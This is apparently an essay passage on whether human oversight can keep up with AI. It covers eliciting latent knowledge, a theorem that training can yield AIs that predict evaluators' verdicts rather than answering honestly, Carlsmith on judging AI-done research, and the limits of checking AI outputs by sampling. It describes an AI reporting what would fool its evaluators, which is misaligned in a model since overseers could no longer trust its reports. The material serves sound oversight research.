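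Better models may write better explanations, but they are probably also better at persuading. In the experiments on assisted rating, people corrected fewer of a model's errors when they had the model's help. A clear explanation therefore helps most when people can test it, for example by using it to predict the outcome of a new case.

Some knowledge may have no short explanation. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, and its predictions can be right even if nobody can briefly explain why a particular protein folds as it does. This example comes from one of the best-known arguments against relying on human understanding to keep pace with AI.

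### The cost of teaching people what an AI knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted pictures look good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake that looks the same on camera. To predict that picture correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the diamond will be gone, and the problem is how to get it to tell people.

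A natural approach is to train the AI to answer questions in simple cases, where people know what happened. But it could learn to do this either by reporting what it has worked out or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls an AI that does the latter a "human simulator". Both kinds of AI give the same answers in the simple cases and differ only when the video would fool a person.

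The paper then considers using AI to improve people's understanding so that they can judge harder cases correctly. It generously assumes that the AI assistants are honest, do scientific research and explain the results as well as they can, and it raises the hope that this might let human understanding keep pace with AI's.

Their objection is that gradient descent and human learning work differently, and they see no reason why the two should acquire the same knowledge for the same effort. Gradient descent trains neural networks by making many small adjustments to reduce their errors, while people learn about the world by forming ideas that they understand and testing them. An AI that could teach people everything the vault AI knows might therefore take much more computing power to train than the vault AI itself. Their example compares a future version of AlphaFold with a model that could also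 explain why each protein folds as it does, which they think could easily take much more computing power to train.

This argument is narrower than the claim that AI will learn faster than people can absorb. It concerns only the computing needed to train a good enough teacher, so it would hold even if people learned instantly from whatever the teacher told them. Either process could take less computing for a given kind of knowledge. The argument needs only a plausible case in which explanation takes more, because the goal is a method that works even in the worst case. The method must also add little to the cost of training the AI, or some developers might leave it out.

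The argument is a good reason for developers not to assume that explanation will keep up with AI capability, but it is not a prediction that explanation will fall behind. If explanation took little effort in the fields that matter most, or if governments required every developer to fund it, the objection would be much weaker.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers letting a training process search for the ideas that would most improve people's predictions, and having people adopt them. This might avoid the work of doing science, but the best ideas might not include familiar concepts such as diamonds. People would then predict very accurately what the camera shows without knowing how to use those predictions to tell whether the diamond is there.

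Even this might not be hopeless. The paper compares it to aliens handing us the computer code that runs our universe. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code by themselves, but perhaps only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to everyday objects. Here too, recognising an answer could be much easier than finding it. But the paper treats this hope as unsatisfactory, because it could not describe how people would recognise the right correspondence.

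### Correct ratings don't guarantee honest answers

The diamond's owner needs only an honest answer from the AI about whether the diamond is still there, and doesn't have to understand how a thief might fool the camera. If training could make AI reliably honest, people would have much less catching up to do.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that a large class of training methods can't guarantee this. They call an answer honest if it is the one that the AI itself considers most probable, whether or not it is true. Their proof applies under these conditions:

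1. The AI earns reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training, but would make some in other situations.
3. The training method has no preference among AIs that perform as well as possible in training.

The theorem states that such a method may produce an AI that predicts the evaluator's verdict, instead of an honest one.

To see the idea behind the proof, suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. An AI that reports its own belief about the code and an AI that predicts the engineer's label will both earn full marks, so training does not favor the honest AI. But when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find, the honest AI reports it, while the other one calls the code correct because the engineer would.

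A related theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training. If an AI can learn the pattern of those mistakes, such as a type of bug that the engineer always misses, then every AI that earns the most reward possible is dishonest, because it has to repeat the engineer's mistakes to do so. Better human judgement is therefore valuable, because without these mistakes an AI can earn the most reward and still be honest, although its honesty isn't guaranteed.

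The theorem doesn't give the probability of that failure. Real training methods may favour honest AIs, perhaps because reporting a belief is simpler than also modelling an evaluator, but nobody has proved that they do. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that choose between AIs by something other than their behaviour, such as what researchers find when they look inside the network.

The second condition matters for pace. If evaluators could judge correctly in every situation the AI might meet, predicting their verdicts would always give the right answer, and the difference between the two AIs would have no practical effect. But people would then have to keep up not only with the training examples but also with everything the AI does afterwards, including work harder than anything in training.

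### Research that nobody can test

In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how well people could judge AI safety research done by AI. Like Leike, he hopes AI can do much of this research. He points out that people can judge a piece of work by examining either the work itself or how it was produced. For example, a reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it.

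These two kinds of evidence depend on each other. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and the suspect doesn't seem able to invent a story that good. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. The same AI output can therefore become harder to judge because the system that produced it has become better at making false things look true.

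Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a number to improve, such as a model's error rate. In ordinary science, people can test ideas by experiment or check the mathematics, and they have a good record of eventually agreeing on the results. In what he calls conceptual research, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. His examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where he notes that people have a much weaker record of agreement and progress. Parts of AI safety research are also conceptual. Researchers can measure how often a model cheats on a test, but they can't easily confirm by experiment that a list of the ways future AI might fail is complete.

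He also doubts that AI help can always make up for a lack of expertise. A large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't judge a new result in string theory, even if AI systems divided the work into small tasks and debated it. Human string theorists might be just as unable to judge superhuman string theory. This intuition is untested. The experiments in which debate helped judges all used questions that some people could already answer.

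Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful because his goal is AI that does safety research as well as the best human experts, who already judge each other's work. People wouldn't have to judge arbitrarily advanced research. He would start with the research that people can test, and have AI use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. In terms of the simple model, this plan is meant to make the help grow with capability.

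Weak evaluation can also slow AI progress. If people can't tell good work from bad in a field, developers will find it harder to train AI in that field, and companies will have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem. The difficulty of AI's work and people's ability to judge it are therefore less independent than the simple model assumes. But Carlsmith notes that developers could avoid this slowdown by training AI mainly on tasks with clear scores until it becomes capable enough to do other things as well. The AI would then produce advanced work in fields where people had never learned to judge it.

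### Are some truths beyond human minds?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether human understanding has a fixed limit. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. He thinks a person with enough time and external memory can follow any explanation, just as an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can run any program. On his view, a more advanced mind might think faster or hold more in memory at once, but people could still understand any idea it could.

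In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that each kind of mind can form only certain concepts, so some truths may be beyond its understanding. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, but it will never grasp quantum physics. McGinn sees no reason why humans should be an exception, and suggests that we can't understand the link between the brain and consciousness.

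It is hard to see how anyone could settle this. A truth that people don't yet understand may be beyond them or may only need more work, and the people trying to understand it can't tell which. Deutsch's comparison with computers is also open to question, because a person can follow every step of an explanation without understanding it. Someone with enough paper could carry out the kernel's check of the Riemann proof by hand and still have no idea why the hypothesis is true.

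The dispute between Deutsch and McGinn over whether people can understand everything may not matter much for overseeing AI. Even if they can, as Deutsch holds, an explanation that takes 24 years to read won't help with a decision due on Friday. And if some truths are closed to us, as McGinn holds, people might still be able to judge everything they need to. The owner of a vault, for example, only has to know whether the diamond is there. People will probably run out of time and attention long before they meet anything that no human could understand.

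### Time and attention

Scientists already report that AI gives them more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of 637 scientists, 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a catalogue of specialised AI models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of them had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

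Checking AI outputs takes up part of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

The scientists reported these figures themselves, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have attracted frequent AI users. A growing backlog isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a scientist with 50 promising ideas is better off than one with five. But Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study hadn't measured the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering.

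The backlog is only weak evidence that human judgement is falling behind. To find out what a protein does, a biologist has to make it and test it in a living system, which takes time however well the biologist understands the prediction. More laboratories or faster robots could shorten the backlog without improving anyone's judgement. But as long as there is a backlog, somebody has to choose what to test first, which takes judgement. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If people respond to having too many ideas to test by choosing the ones that are easiest to check, they will get less practice at judging the difficult ones.

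Scientists seem to give more attention to harder work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. They may also have checked other answers without sending another message, by reading them carefully or testing them in the laboratory.

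Mathematics doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments, so human attention is the main limit. In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a proof through a social process, in which mathematicians read it, criticise it and use it in their own work. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. They call the release "industrial pollution" and say that flooding the literature guarantees that human attention will not keep up with the work of separating signal from noise. Tao's prediction of growing backlogs is similar but more measured.

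People don't have to give every proof the same attention, so "guarantees" is too strong. Proof checkers can reject many false proofs, and mathematicians can concentrate on results that interest them, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis. An unread proof can also wait ten years without harm, but an AI agent's plan to change a company's software can't wait that long, because someone has to approve or reject it before the agent acts.

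When an AI produces too much to read, people can check a random sample. If 1% of its outputs are seriously flawed, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the AI has produced ten thousand outputs or ten million. People could keep up with any volume of work this way, as long as they can recognise the flaws. But sampling works badly for rare disasters. If one output in a million is dangerous, people would have to check about three million to have the same chance of finding one.
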